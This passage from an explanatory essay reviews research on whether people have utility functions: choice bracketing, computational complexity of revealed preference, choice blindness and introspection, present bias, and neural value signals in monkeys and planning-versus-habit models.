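| Two | C: lose $750 for certain | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing |

Most people (73%) chose A and D. Together they give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman offered people the two combinations already added up, everyone chose the better one. In a later experiment with real money, 28% still chose A and D, and only 11% chose B and C.

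No utility function that depends only on total money, and increases with it, can explain choosing A and D. A sum of separate utilities for the two decisions can, but only if it treats a dollar from one decision as a different good from a dollar from the other.

Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed experiments to tell whether each participant made decisions separately or jointly. Participants divided several budgets, knowing that only the combined result would count. In one experiment they invested money, in another they shared it between people, and in the third they bought fictitious goods whose value the researchers had fixed. A utility function should fit a person's choices budget by budget if they consider each budget separately, which is called narrow bracketing, and should fit the totals if they consider the budgets together.

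About 40–43% of participants passed only the narrow test, 0–15% passed only the joint test, and the rest failed both. Ellis and Freeman then classified each participant by the model that fitted best, after adjusting for how easy each model is to satisfy. They classed 73% as narrow bracketers, 14% as considering the budgets together and 5% as in between.

These results fit Camara's prediction about behaviour, but they don't confirm the explanation. The 1981 problem has only four combinations, so computing time can't explain why people bracketed it. People may have learned to make each decision separately because it works for larger problems, or they may not have noticed that the decisions were connected. Ellis and Freeman did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

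### An easy function for past purchases

Finding the best basket within a shopper's budget can be intractable. But in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011), Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved that if any utility function fits a record of someone's purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximise. Their companion article *Complexity and economics* (2011) adds that this function is easy to maximise under every budget, including those not in the record.

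As with GARP, the result is interesting only if we require that having more is better. Otherwise, as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out, a constant utility function would fit any purchases.

The hiker's bag shows how a more informative function can still be easy to maximise. Suppose she packed for three trips with limits of 8, 10 and 12 kg, and filled her bag exactly to the limit each time. We can give a bag a utility of 3 if it contains everything she took on the 12 kg trip, otherwise 2 if it contains everything from the 10 kg trip, otherwise 1 if it contains everything from the 8 kg trip, and otherwise 0. She can maximise this function by checking her three old bags from heaviest to lightest and taking the first one within the limit. This takes at most three checks instead of a billion, and it gives the right answer for all three trips.

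The function is much less useful for her next trip. If the limit is 9 kg, it still gives the highest utility to the old 8 kg bag and doesn't predict how she would use the extra kilogram. She might well repack completely.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth make this objection in general terms in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2018). A utility function constructed this way is typically as long as the record it came from, and it tends to overfit. If the shopper really is maximising an intractable function, a function that is easy to maximise can't keep predicting her choices, because maximising it would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution.

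Zadimoghaddam and Roth cite a proof by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that if we assume only that a shopper prefers more to less, no finite record of her purchases is enough to guarantee accurate predictions. Prediction becomes possible under stronger assumptions, such as that each unit of a good is always worth the same to her. In that case, if she buys a larger share of the available tea than of the available cake when tea costs twice as much, tea must be worth at least twice as much to her. Zadimoghaddam and Roth combine many such comparisons into a fast method for predicting her later purchases. The number of observations it needs grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of goods.

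The results of Camara and of Echenique and colleagues are compatible, since one concerns choices between gambles from every possible menu and the other concerns a finite record of purchases. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) deny that an as-if theory can ignore how difficult the calculations are. They argue that if a person's choices match those of an intractable model, she has solved an intractable problem, whether or not she consciously calculated anything. This is right if her choices match the model on every menu. But she could match it on 50 past purchases without solving anything so hard, because a function that is easy to maximise would fit them too. An as-if theorist can therefore summarise past choices without worrying about computation, but can't assume that the person will keep finding the best option as her problems grow.

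### Maximising within limits

People who can't compute the best option might still make the best use of the thinking they can do. *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing* (Howes, Lewis and Singh, 2014) describes a way to model this. The modeller specifies what a person has experienced, what her mind can do and what she values, then finds the best strategy her mind could carry out. For a hiker who has time to try only 14 loads, the modeller would look for the best way to decide which 14 to try.

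This approach can explain biases that ordinary utility maximisation can't. Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions* (2012) describes the economist Yuval Salant's model of a simple machine that chooses from a list. To be sure of choosing the best item, the machine needs a separate memory state for every item on the list. With fewer states, even the best possible machine is biased towards items near the beginning or end. People have similar biases. For example, voters tend to favour the first candidates on a ballot.

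The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd object that optimising under limits doesn't avoid intractability, because finding the best strategy for a limited mind may be harder than solving the original problem. A modeller can answer that evolution or practice may have found the strategy already, so the person doesn't have to. But neither is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so this answer needs evidence.

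A more serious worry is that a modeller can adjust the limits to fit any behaviour. In work that Howes and colleagues describe, Holmes and Cohen calculated how people should trade speed against accuracy when choosing repeatedly between two alternatives. People did worse than this, so Holmes and Cohen suggested two further limits: people judge time imprecisely, and fine-tuning a strategy takes effort. With these limits added, the same behaviour could be optimal. At the extreme, a modeller could say that the only strategy a person's mind can carry out is the one that person uses. The person would then be optimal whatever they did, just as every agent maximises Dewey's 1-or-0 function.

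Howes and colleagues say that their assumption that people are optimal is "maintained (but not tested)", and they treat a failed prediction as a reason to revise the limits. They use optimality to work out what a theory of the limits predicts. This is reasonable if there is independent evidence for the limits. For example, a researcher could measure people's memory with a separate test, use the results to predict which bags they will fail to pack, and not change the limits afterwards.

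Such tests may need to measure several limits at once. *Not so smart?* used Murawski and Bossaerts's eight packing problems to study "smart" drugs, and found that the drugs increased people's effort but made it less effective. A model with a single limit on effort would have predicted better packing.

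## How far does conscious calculation match what people choose?

We could ask the hiker how she decided what to pack. Suppose she says that she compared the items by weight and usefulness and took the best combination she could find. There are three ways in which this account could come apart from what she did:

- She may not have calculated at all, and simply packed what she took last time.
- She may have worked out the best load on paper and then packed something else.
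- She may be wrong about her reasons. She says she left out the cooking kit because it was heavy, but in fact she never saw it at the back of the cupboard.

On the as-if reading, a utility function only has to fit what a person packs for a trip, so it doesn't matter whether she calculated or can explain her choices. It matters more if she doesn't follow her plan, because if she buys a cooking kit for the trip and then leaves it behind, the same function may not fit both choices.

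On the mentalist reading, utilities could cause a person's choice without any conscious calculation, so its absence doesn't refute that reading. A more serious problem arises if she values one load most but packs another, because something other than her utilities then determined her choice. Mistakes about why one chose are a problem mainly for mentalists who think a person can find her utilities by introspection. Mentalists who infer utilities indirectly lose only one source of evidence.

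People clearly skip calculations that would help them, such as adding up the outcomes of the two decisions Tversky and Kahneman posed. It is harder to find out whether people know the reasons for their choices.

### Reasons that can't be true

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When someone explains what she did, she relies on a general theory about what causes such behaviour. Her explanation will be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

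Much of their evidence came from experiments that changed people's behaviour without changing what they said. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. Some heard that the research was very important, and others heard only that the experimenter was curious. The people given the weaker reason learned faster the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if they had justified taking part by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't describe the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did.

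In another experiment, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The fake heartbeat stayed steady for the snakes and sped up for slides that warned of an electric shock. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who thought the sounds were just noise, but their reported fear of snakes did not change.

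People can also change their minds without noticing. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the view in their essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the one they had held then.

These experiments mostly compare groups, which limits what they can show about any one person's reasons. Someone given the poor reason for the shocks doesn't know how she would have reacted to the good one, so she could hardly report the difference, even with perfect access to her own thoughts. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people can't report, and that some of the studies behind their argument used unsuitable statistical tests. Judging how much a shock hurts is also quite different from comparing a few options and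 picking one.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect people giving false reasons for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of these pairs, he used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

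People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases (13%), and in no more than 26% when the researchers also counted every later sign of having noticed. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed the swap somewhat more often than those who had two or five seconds. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference.

Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so those features can't have been the reason for the original choice. Others fitted only the face the person had chosen. For example, one woman holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had picked it for the smile.

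The same group (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) later observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that psychologists constantly cite Nisbett and Wilson, but that no experimental research programme had continued their work. Many studies have since followed up on choice blindness, the group's name for the effect of the swapped photographs. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computer version in Singapore, in which people noticed 16.9% of swaps immediately. Explaining a choice they hadn't made also shifted their preferences towards the face they had been given, though the shift lasted minutes rather than days.

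### Did they really not notice?

A person might notice that something is wrong but be too embarrassed to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. But the detection rate depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports an experiment with 87 adolescents in which only about 10% noticed at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had. Some of them may have been claiming this with hindsight.

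*Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues from pupil measurements and behaviour that many participants do detect the false outcome. A person can fail to notice a swap, or notice it and not report it. She may also accept the wrong face because she had only a vague impression of the one she chose. Forgetting doesn't seem to be enough to explain the effect, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, an experiment in which people noticed 107 of 264 changes (40.5%) to ratings they had given.

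Johansson and colleagues measured how similar the two faces looked, but two very different faces can be equally attractive. In utility terms, someone who is nearly indifferent between them loses almost nothing by accepting the wrong one, and she has little reason to remember which she picked. The Singapore results fit this idea, because once people had caught one swap, their certainty about a choice predicted whether they would catch another. *People confabulate with high confidence* likewise links made-up explanations to decisions that already had weak support in the person's mind.

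Choice blindness is good evidence that people can give a false reason for a choice while believing it is true. It is much weaker evidence about the reasons people give for choices they really made. A woman who has been misled about which face she chose can't give a true reason for choosing it, because she didn't choose it. Johansson and colleagues mention the "radical reading" that people normally make up their reasons, but their experiment can't establish it.

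### What mattered when choosing a home

If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain themselves with general theories, an onlooker who shares those theories should be able to explain a person's choices as well as that person can. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, using a table that listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much each attribute had mattered and how they had combined the attributes.

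To check these reports, the researchers needed a separate estimate of how each person had chosen. In the standard model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x₁ is the home's score on the first attribute and w₁ is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. But people also use shortcuts. They may look at a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much.

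In an invented example, a renter gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.4 and quiet 0.3. Home A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 on these attributes, and home B scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh every attribute | 0.89 | 1.01 | B |
| Look only at size | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Treat all three attributes as equally important | 1.4 | 2.1 | B |
| Note which home is better on each attribute, then add up the weights | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |

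We can't infer which method she used from one choice, but 100 choices narrow it down. Morris and colleagues calculated how probable each person's choices were under each of six methods (the standard one, the shortcuts and their combinations), using the Boltzmann rule to allow for errors. They penalised the more flexible methods because those can fit almost any set of choices. When they tested the procedure on simulated people, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

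The researchers ran the experiment twice with homes and once with films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The match between reported and fitted weights is a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
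| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who identified their whole method correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are high. People knew what mattered to them much better than they knew how they had combined those considerations. Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. The senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The experts' forecast for the choice of method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

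Other participants saw everything one of the original choosers had been offered and had chosen, and earned money for describing that person's weights and method accurately. Their descriptions correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The correlations for the choosers' own reports were higher by 0.17 and 0.25, even though the choosers weren't paid for accuracy. So an onlooker can work out a good deal from choices and common sense, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, but people also know something about their own choices that an onlooker doesn't.

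This extra knowledge might not come from introspection. A woman may remember hating a noisy flat and infer that traffic mattered to her this time. Morris and colleagues think such memories are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they accept that their data don't rule this out.

The conditions also made it easier for participants to report how they chose. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table named every attribute that could matter, whereas a photograph of a face comes with no such list. Someone who decides after ten homes to take whichever is bigger has put her rule into words and can repeat it later. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's own ratings of how well they understand themselves didn't predict how accurate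 they were.

Across all the studies, the standard model, in which people weigh every attribute, best fit the choices of only 40% of participants. About half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films.

Most of these shortcuts still give each home its own value, so a utility function can describe them. For example, someone who looks only at size maximises size. The exception is choosing whichever home is better on more attributes, because a home then has no score until there is another to compare it with. This method can produce circular preferences. Suppose three attributes matter equally, and three homes rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for size, B, C, A for kitchen and C, A, B for quiet. A then beats B on two attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

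### Is it better not to think?

In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) claimed that people make complicated choices better when they don't consciously think about the options. They argued that conscious thought is precise but can handle only a little information at once, whereas unconscious thought can combine a great deal.

In the first experiment, people read about four imaginary cars. The best car had 75% good attributes, two had 50% and the worst had 25%. For the next four minutes, some people thought about the cars and others solved anagrams. With four attributes per car, the people who thought about the cars usually picked the best one. With 12 attributes they did badly, while those who solved anagrams did about as well as with four. Each group had only 18 to 22 people.

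Dijksterhuis and colleagues also asked shoppers how satisfied they were with what they had bought. Customers of the furniture chain IKEA were more satisfied if they had thought little about their purchase beforehand, while customers of a department store that sold simpler things were more satisfied if they had thought a lot. But the study included only 27 shoppers from each shop, and thinking little about a sofa isn't the same as thinking about it unconsciously. People may also think longest about purchases they already have doubts about.

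The car result also has a simpler explanation. *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously?* (Bownds, 2006) reproduces a letter to the journal *Science* which pointed out that the statements about the four cars were easy to confuse. Four minutes of going over them from memory could muddle them further, whereas someone buying a real car can look at the brochure again.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 students, under the conditions supporters of the theory had found most favourable. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after three minutes of word puzzles, choosing between four cars or four apartments with 12 properties each. After thinking, 58.2% picked the best option, compared with 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

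Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 results from published experiments of this kind. Of these, 45 showed no statistically significant difference between distraction and thinking, 12 showed that distraction was better and four showed that thinking was better. The results that favoured distraction came from studies with few participants. On average, distraction improved choices by 0.15 standard deviations, but small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing, probably because nobody had published them. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero.

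This is strong evidence against an advantage for unconscious thought in this task, but it gives little support to conscious calculation either. Students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who had to spend three minutes did no better. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people had already decided while reading.

In these experiments, the "best" option is the one with the most good properties, as if everyone cared equally about all of them. A driver who needs a large boot and doesn't care about cup holders could choose the car that maximises her own utility and still be counted as having made a mistake.

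### Plans that people don't follow

Someone can also think carefully, reach a conclusion and then do something else. Suppose a woman decides on Sunday to go to an exercise class on Monday evening. The effort will reduce her utility by 6 units during the class, and better health will add 10 units afterwards. Like many people, she cares more about the present than the future, so she halves the value of anything that isn't happening now.

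| | Effort | Health | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | −3 | +5 | +2 | Plan to go |
| On Monday evening | −6 | +5 | −1 | Stay at home |

Her calculations on Sunday and Monday are both correct. They differ because the effort counts for twice as much once it is about to begin. Economists call this present bias. If this explanation is right, she will make the same plan next week and break it again.

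Suppose someone pays on Sunday for a Monday class, when she could have kept the money, and then stays at home. A utility function that ranks staying at home above going to the class fits her choice on Monday but not her decision to pay. We can fit both choices by treating "going, as seen from Sunday" and "going, as seen from Monday" as different options, but then we can't use the function to predict from her plans what she will do.

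She might also stay at home for ordinary reasons, such as rain or an unusually hard day at work. Offering her a penalty could help distinguish these from a change in what she wants. For example, she could give a friend $50 on Sunday and get it back only if she goes. Someone who expects to follow her plan, or to depart from it only for a good reason, gains nothing from the penalty. If she accepts the offer, she probably expects to want something different on Monday from what she wants now.

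The best-measured mismatch between what people work out and what they choose is the preference reversal, in which someone puts a higher price on one bet but chooses the other. Pricing a bet requires judging its worth, so the person seems to calculate and then act otherwise. But these mismatches occur in both directions, and noise may explain some of them, so we can't assume that the choice is always a lapse from a considered judgement expressed in the price.

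### When the two utility functions differ

We can therefore give the same person two utility functions, one fitted to her choices and one elicited from her answers. The fitted function describes what she tends to pick from menus like those she has faced, including the effects of her shortcuts and habits. The elicited function describes what she believes matters to her, or sometimes what she thinks should matter. The two were nearly the same for many of the people who chose between homes.

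Small differences mean little because Morris and colleagues compared only nine weights per person, and they point out that correlations based on so few numbers are noisy. Their models also assume that people use the same weights and method throughout, so a mismatch can come from the model as well as from the person.

Suppose a renter says that quiet matters most to her, but her choices fit a function that gives nearly all the weight to size. An as-if theorist would decide between this function and one based on what she says by testing which better predicts her next twenty choices. The fitted function has an advantage if the new choices resemble the old ones. It may lose that advantage if a letting agent shows her round the homes, because she will then hear the traffic instead of reading a noise figure in a table.

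A mentalist wants to know why the functions differ. Perhaps the renter misread the table and thought that a high number for traffic meant a quiet street. If she changes her choices when someone points this out, her answers were right about what she wanted and the fitted function reflected her mistake. But if she understood the table and keeps choosing large homes on noisy streets, she was more likely wrong about what she wanted. She may have said "quiet" because it seemed a sensible thing for a renter to want.

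A person's answers can also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which is that a customer's orders alone can't tell us whether she likes tea and chooses well or hates it and chooses badly. If she says she likes tea, most of us would consider the matter settled, on the assumption that people usually know and say what they like. The results with homes make this assumption reasonable for what matters to someone, but less so for how she combines those things. The swapped photographs are a reason not to extend it to every explanation she gives.

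The woman who skips her exercise class is a different case, because she needn't be mistaken about anything. On Sunday she wants to go to Monday's class, but on Monday she doesn't. A utility function fitted to her Monday choices predicts whether she will attend, while one based on her Sunday answers predicts whether she will accept the $50 penalty. A friend who wants to help her must decide which function to act on, and he can't settle that from her choices or her answers.

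## Does the brain hold one value for each option?

A person's choices and what she says about them are both outward signs of what she wants. If utilities are real quantities that help cause choices, as mentalists believe, researchers should also be able to find them in her brain.

To count as the utility of an option, a brain signal must rise with how much a person prefers that option, and not just with a property that often accompanies preference, such as sweetness. It must use one scale for different goods, so that two drinks the person likes equally produce the same signal even if they taste nothing alike. It must also influence the person's choice, because a signal could track preferences without affecting what the person chooses.

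### Water and Kool-Aid

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two drinks in varying amounts. In one session the drinks were water and unsweetened Kool-Aid. The monkey preferred water when the amounts were equal, but was roughly indifferent between one measure of water and four of Kool-Aid.

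Researchers get a more exact exchange rate by fitting an S-shaped curve to all the choices in a session. In later experiments, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, used a curve of this form (leaving out a term for the order of the offers):

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ · log(q_B / q_A)).

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts of the two drinks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at 0. The monkey is therefore indifferent when a₀ + a₁ · log(q_B / q_A) = 0, or q_B / q_A = e^(−a₀/a₁). The number a₁ measures how consistent its choices are. If a₁ is 3 and the exchange rate is 4.1, the monkey will take 8.2 measures of Kool-Aid over one of water about 98% of the time.

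Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's fitted rate for water and Kool-Aid was 4.1. They found neurons that followed the value of the chosen drink, neurons that followed the value of one of the drinks on offer, and neurons that responded to which drink the monkey chose. Here is what each kind would follow for some invented offers, with values in measures of Kool-Aid:

| Offer | Likely choice | Value of the chosen drink | Value of the Kool-Aid on offer | Taste of the chosen drink |
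|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 water, 2 Kool-Aid | Water | 4.1 | 2 | Water |
| 2 water, 4 Kool-Aid | Water | 8.2 | 4 | Water |
| 1 water, 10 Kool-Aid | Kool-Aid | 10 | 10 | Kool-Aid |

The chosen-value neurons are the best evidence for a single scale, because their firing fits the amounts of the drinks only after we convert water into Kool-Aid at the rate the monkey's choices imply. But the monkey can't be using them to compare the drinks, since they follow the value of whichever drink it picks. It could be using the offer-value neurons, but within one session a neuron that followed the value of Kool-Aid would look the same as one that followed its amount.

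These neurons encoded the same values whether a drink appeared on the left or the right, so they weren't simply preparing a movement. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, also found that the responses to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juice was on offer. We would expect this if each option had its own value, regardless of the alternatives.

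A neuron might also fire more for a better option only because the monkey is more likely to choose it. Glimcher describes an experiment that used a strategic game to separate an option's value from the likelihood of choosing it. Neurons in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, fired more as an option's value rose, even when the monkey was no more likely to choose it. Their firing did not change when the likelihood changed but the value stayed the same.

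*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* lists a dozen studies that found neurons in numerous brain regions representing the values of offered or chosen goods, so the brain doesn't appear to keep its values in one place.

### Raising a value with electricity

To test whether these signals influence choices, Ballesta and colleagues passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. In one experiment the two offers appeared one after the other. A strong current (at least 100 microamps) during either offer made the monkeys favour the other. It seems to have interfered with valuing the juice on the screen at the time. During the second offer it also made their choices more erratic, perhaps because that is when they compared the two.

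This shows that the area matters, but we learn little about what its neurons represent by disrupting it. A better test would be to raise the value of one juice by stimulating only the neurons for that juice, and see whether the monkey chooses it more. An electrode can't do this because the neurons for different juices are mixed together.

Ballesta and colleagues got round this by using the neurons' adjustment to the range of values on offer. When the offers of a juice vary widely in value during a session, the neurons for that juice respond less to each extra unit of value. Suppose offers of juice A are worth between 0 and 10, offers of juice B are worth between 0 and 5, and each group of neurons raises its firing rate by 20 spikes per second from the bottom of its range to the top.

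| | Range of values | Spikes per unit of value | Extra value from 2 extra spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice A | 0–10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Juice B | 0–5 | 4 | 0.5 |

A weak current that adds the same number of spikes to both groups should therefore raise the value of A more than that of B, so the monkey should choose A more often. If B has the wider range, the current should make the monkey choose B more often.

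In 97 sessions with two monkeys and a current of 50 microamps, the bias went in the predicted direction and was larger when the two ranges differed more. On 33 occasions the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts on offer. The bias typically shifted with the ranges, so neither the juices nor the position of the electrode can explain it. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more.

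This is good evidence that activity in these neurons helps to cause choices, but weaker evidence that they use a common scale. The prediction would be the same if they represented amounts of juice and a later stage converted those amounts into values. Ballesta and colleagues attribute the bias to the offer-value neurons, whereas the clearest evidence for a common scale comes from the chosen-value neurons.

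The adjustment to range also means that the same firing rate can stand for different values, depending on the range of offers. If monkeys chose by comparing the raw firing rates, changing the range would change their preferences. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that their preferences stay the same, and infers that a later part of the circuit corrects for the adjustment.

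Experiments that switch off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off the middle part in rats did not affect their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The method was clearly working, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the outer part in mice made their exchange rates between juices change erratically. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats' choices depended on both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, a connected region deeper in the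 brain. The species, the tasks and the exact parts of the brain all varied, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Perhaps some choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex while others can be made using other brain regions.

### Could an animal choose without values?

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that findings of this kind don't require the brain to hold economic values. Researchers work out an animal's values from its choices, so anything in the brain that helps to produce those choices is likely to correlate with the values, whether or not it represents them. People and animals can also choose by rules of thumb, like the café customer with a memorised list of drinks, or learn what to do in each situation without first learning what each option is worth.

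Suppose a customer gets 10 units of enjoyment from tea and 9 from coffee. If she learns values, her brain ends up storing values close to 10 and 9. If she learns only what to do, she might develop a tendency to order tea, which grows a little whenever tea turns out better than her average drink. After enough visits she orders tea almost every time, just as she would if coffee were worth nothing to her. The strength of this tendency is a real quantity in her brain and causes her choices, but it doesn't measure how much she likes tea.

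*Multi-stage mental process for economic choice in capuchins* (Padoa-Schioppa, Jandolo and Visalberghi, 2006) describes a similar as-if view of animal choice as a leading one in economics and biology. On that view, an animal's choices come from learned associations, and its values exist only in a researcher's later description of those choices.

A defender of neural values can reply that learning a separate response to every pair of options would be very inefficient. For each new food, an animal that learned this way would need a new response for every food it already knew, rather than just one new value. An animal with a value for each food could also choose sensibly between two familiar foods it had never seen together. Both points count against learning pair by pair, but an animal could instead learn how to respond to features such as sweetness and size, and those responses would also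 carry over to new pairs.

The stimulation results are a stronger reply, because any rival theory has to explain why the same current in the same place favours one juice when its range is wide and the other when the ranges change. Hayden and Niv's view is compatible with this if the neurons represent how much of each juice is coming and the animal has learned how to respond. Researchers still disagree about whether anything in the brain measures every option on a common scale before the choice, and nobody has yet shown that the neurons with the clearest common scale do this.

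### Planning, habit and reflex

Even if the brain uses values, it may calculate them in more than one way. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) summarises the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's theory that three systems contribute to each choice.

The planning, or model-based, system works out where each action is likely to lead and how good the results would be. The habitual, or model-free, system uses each action's stored value (how good it has usually been) and keeps no record of why. The reflexive, or Pavlovian, system makes an animal approach things like food and withdraw from things like pain, whether or not this helps. In an experiment that Dayan mentions, animals kept approaching food even though it receded when they approached and came closer when they retreated.

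Dayan illustrates the difference between planning and habit with an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese. If the animal learns that the cheese has been poisoned, planning will lead it to stop pressing. Its habitual system will still assign the lever a high value, because pressing it has not yet led to anything bad.

A standard rule for updating a stored value V after a result worth r is

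V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a café customer has a stored value of 8 for tea and 5 for coffee, and α is 0.25. The café then changes its supplier, and the new tea is worth only 2 to her. After one cup her stored value for tea falls to 6.5, after another to about 5.4, and after a third to about 4.5. If she chooses by habit, she drinks three cups of bad tea before she switches to coffee. If she plans and has read a review of the new tea, she switches at once.

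In both cases she might value the taste of tea and coffee in the same way, but her habits are out of date. Dayan notes that even if all three systems shared one utility function for outcomes, they could still favour different actions.

### The two-step task

In 2011 the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published an experiment designed to detect planning and habit in the same person. In each round, the person picks symbol A or symbol B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. She then picks one of two further symbols on that screen and may win some money. The chances of winning change slowly, so she has to keep learning.

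The informative rounds are those in which her choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose she picks A, lands on the blue screen, and wins. The win raises A's value in her habitual system, so she should pick A again. But if she plans, she will realise that the blue screen is now more attractive and that B is more likely to lead there. For instance, if she thinks her chance of winning is 60% on the blue screen and 50% on the pink one, then A gives her a 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 53% chance of winning, and B gives her 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 57%.

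| What happened after she picked a symbol | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| The usual screen, and she won | The same symbol | The same symbol |
| The usual screen, and she didn't win | The other symbol | The other symbol |
| The unusual screen, and she won | The same symbol | The other symbol |
| The unusual screen, and she didn't win | The other symbol | The same symbol |

People used both habit and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their choice overall, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether the screen was the usual one, as planning predicts.

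This pattern doesn't prove that two separate systems were at work, because someone who planned on every round but misunderstood how the symbols led to the screens could also produce a mixture. Daw and colleagues found signs of both kinds of learning in the same signal in the ventral striatum, and took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate habitual learner.

Glimcher reports that searches for competing systems in other kinds of choice have ended similarly. One theory held that people have an impulsive system, which values only immediate rewards, and a patient one, which values later rewards too. An early brain-scanning study seemed to find the impulsive system, because two brain areas responded to immediate rewards but not to delayed ones. But the same areas also responded to delayed rewards when these were large enough. Each person's brain response fell with delay in the same way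 as the value implied by their choices, and people who chose less consistently had less consistent brain signals. Three later reviews that combined hundreds of studies also supported a single value signal.

That is evidence against separate systems each keeping its own value until the moment of choice. It doesn't rule out several systems feeding into one signal, which is how Muehlhauser describes the theory.

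### A utility function in the planning system?

Muehlhauser suggested that the planning system might contain something like a person's true utility function, hidden because habits and reflexes also affect behaviour. He thought that, on reflection, he might accept the planning system's preferences as his own values and reject those of the habit and reflex systems as simpler approximations. He hoped this could help decide what an advanced AI should do on people's behalf. He offered the idea tentatively and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the planning system uses a coherent utility function.

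This view has some merit. Unlike Dewey's 1-or-0 function, the planning system keeps goals separate from beliefs, so it can respond when either changes. If a woman drives towards her old office on a Saturday out of habit, few people would say part of her wants to be at work.

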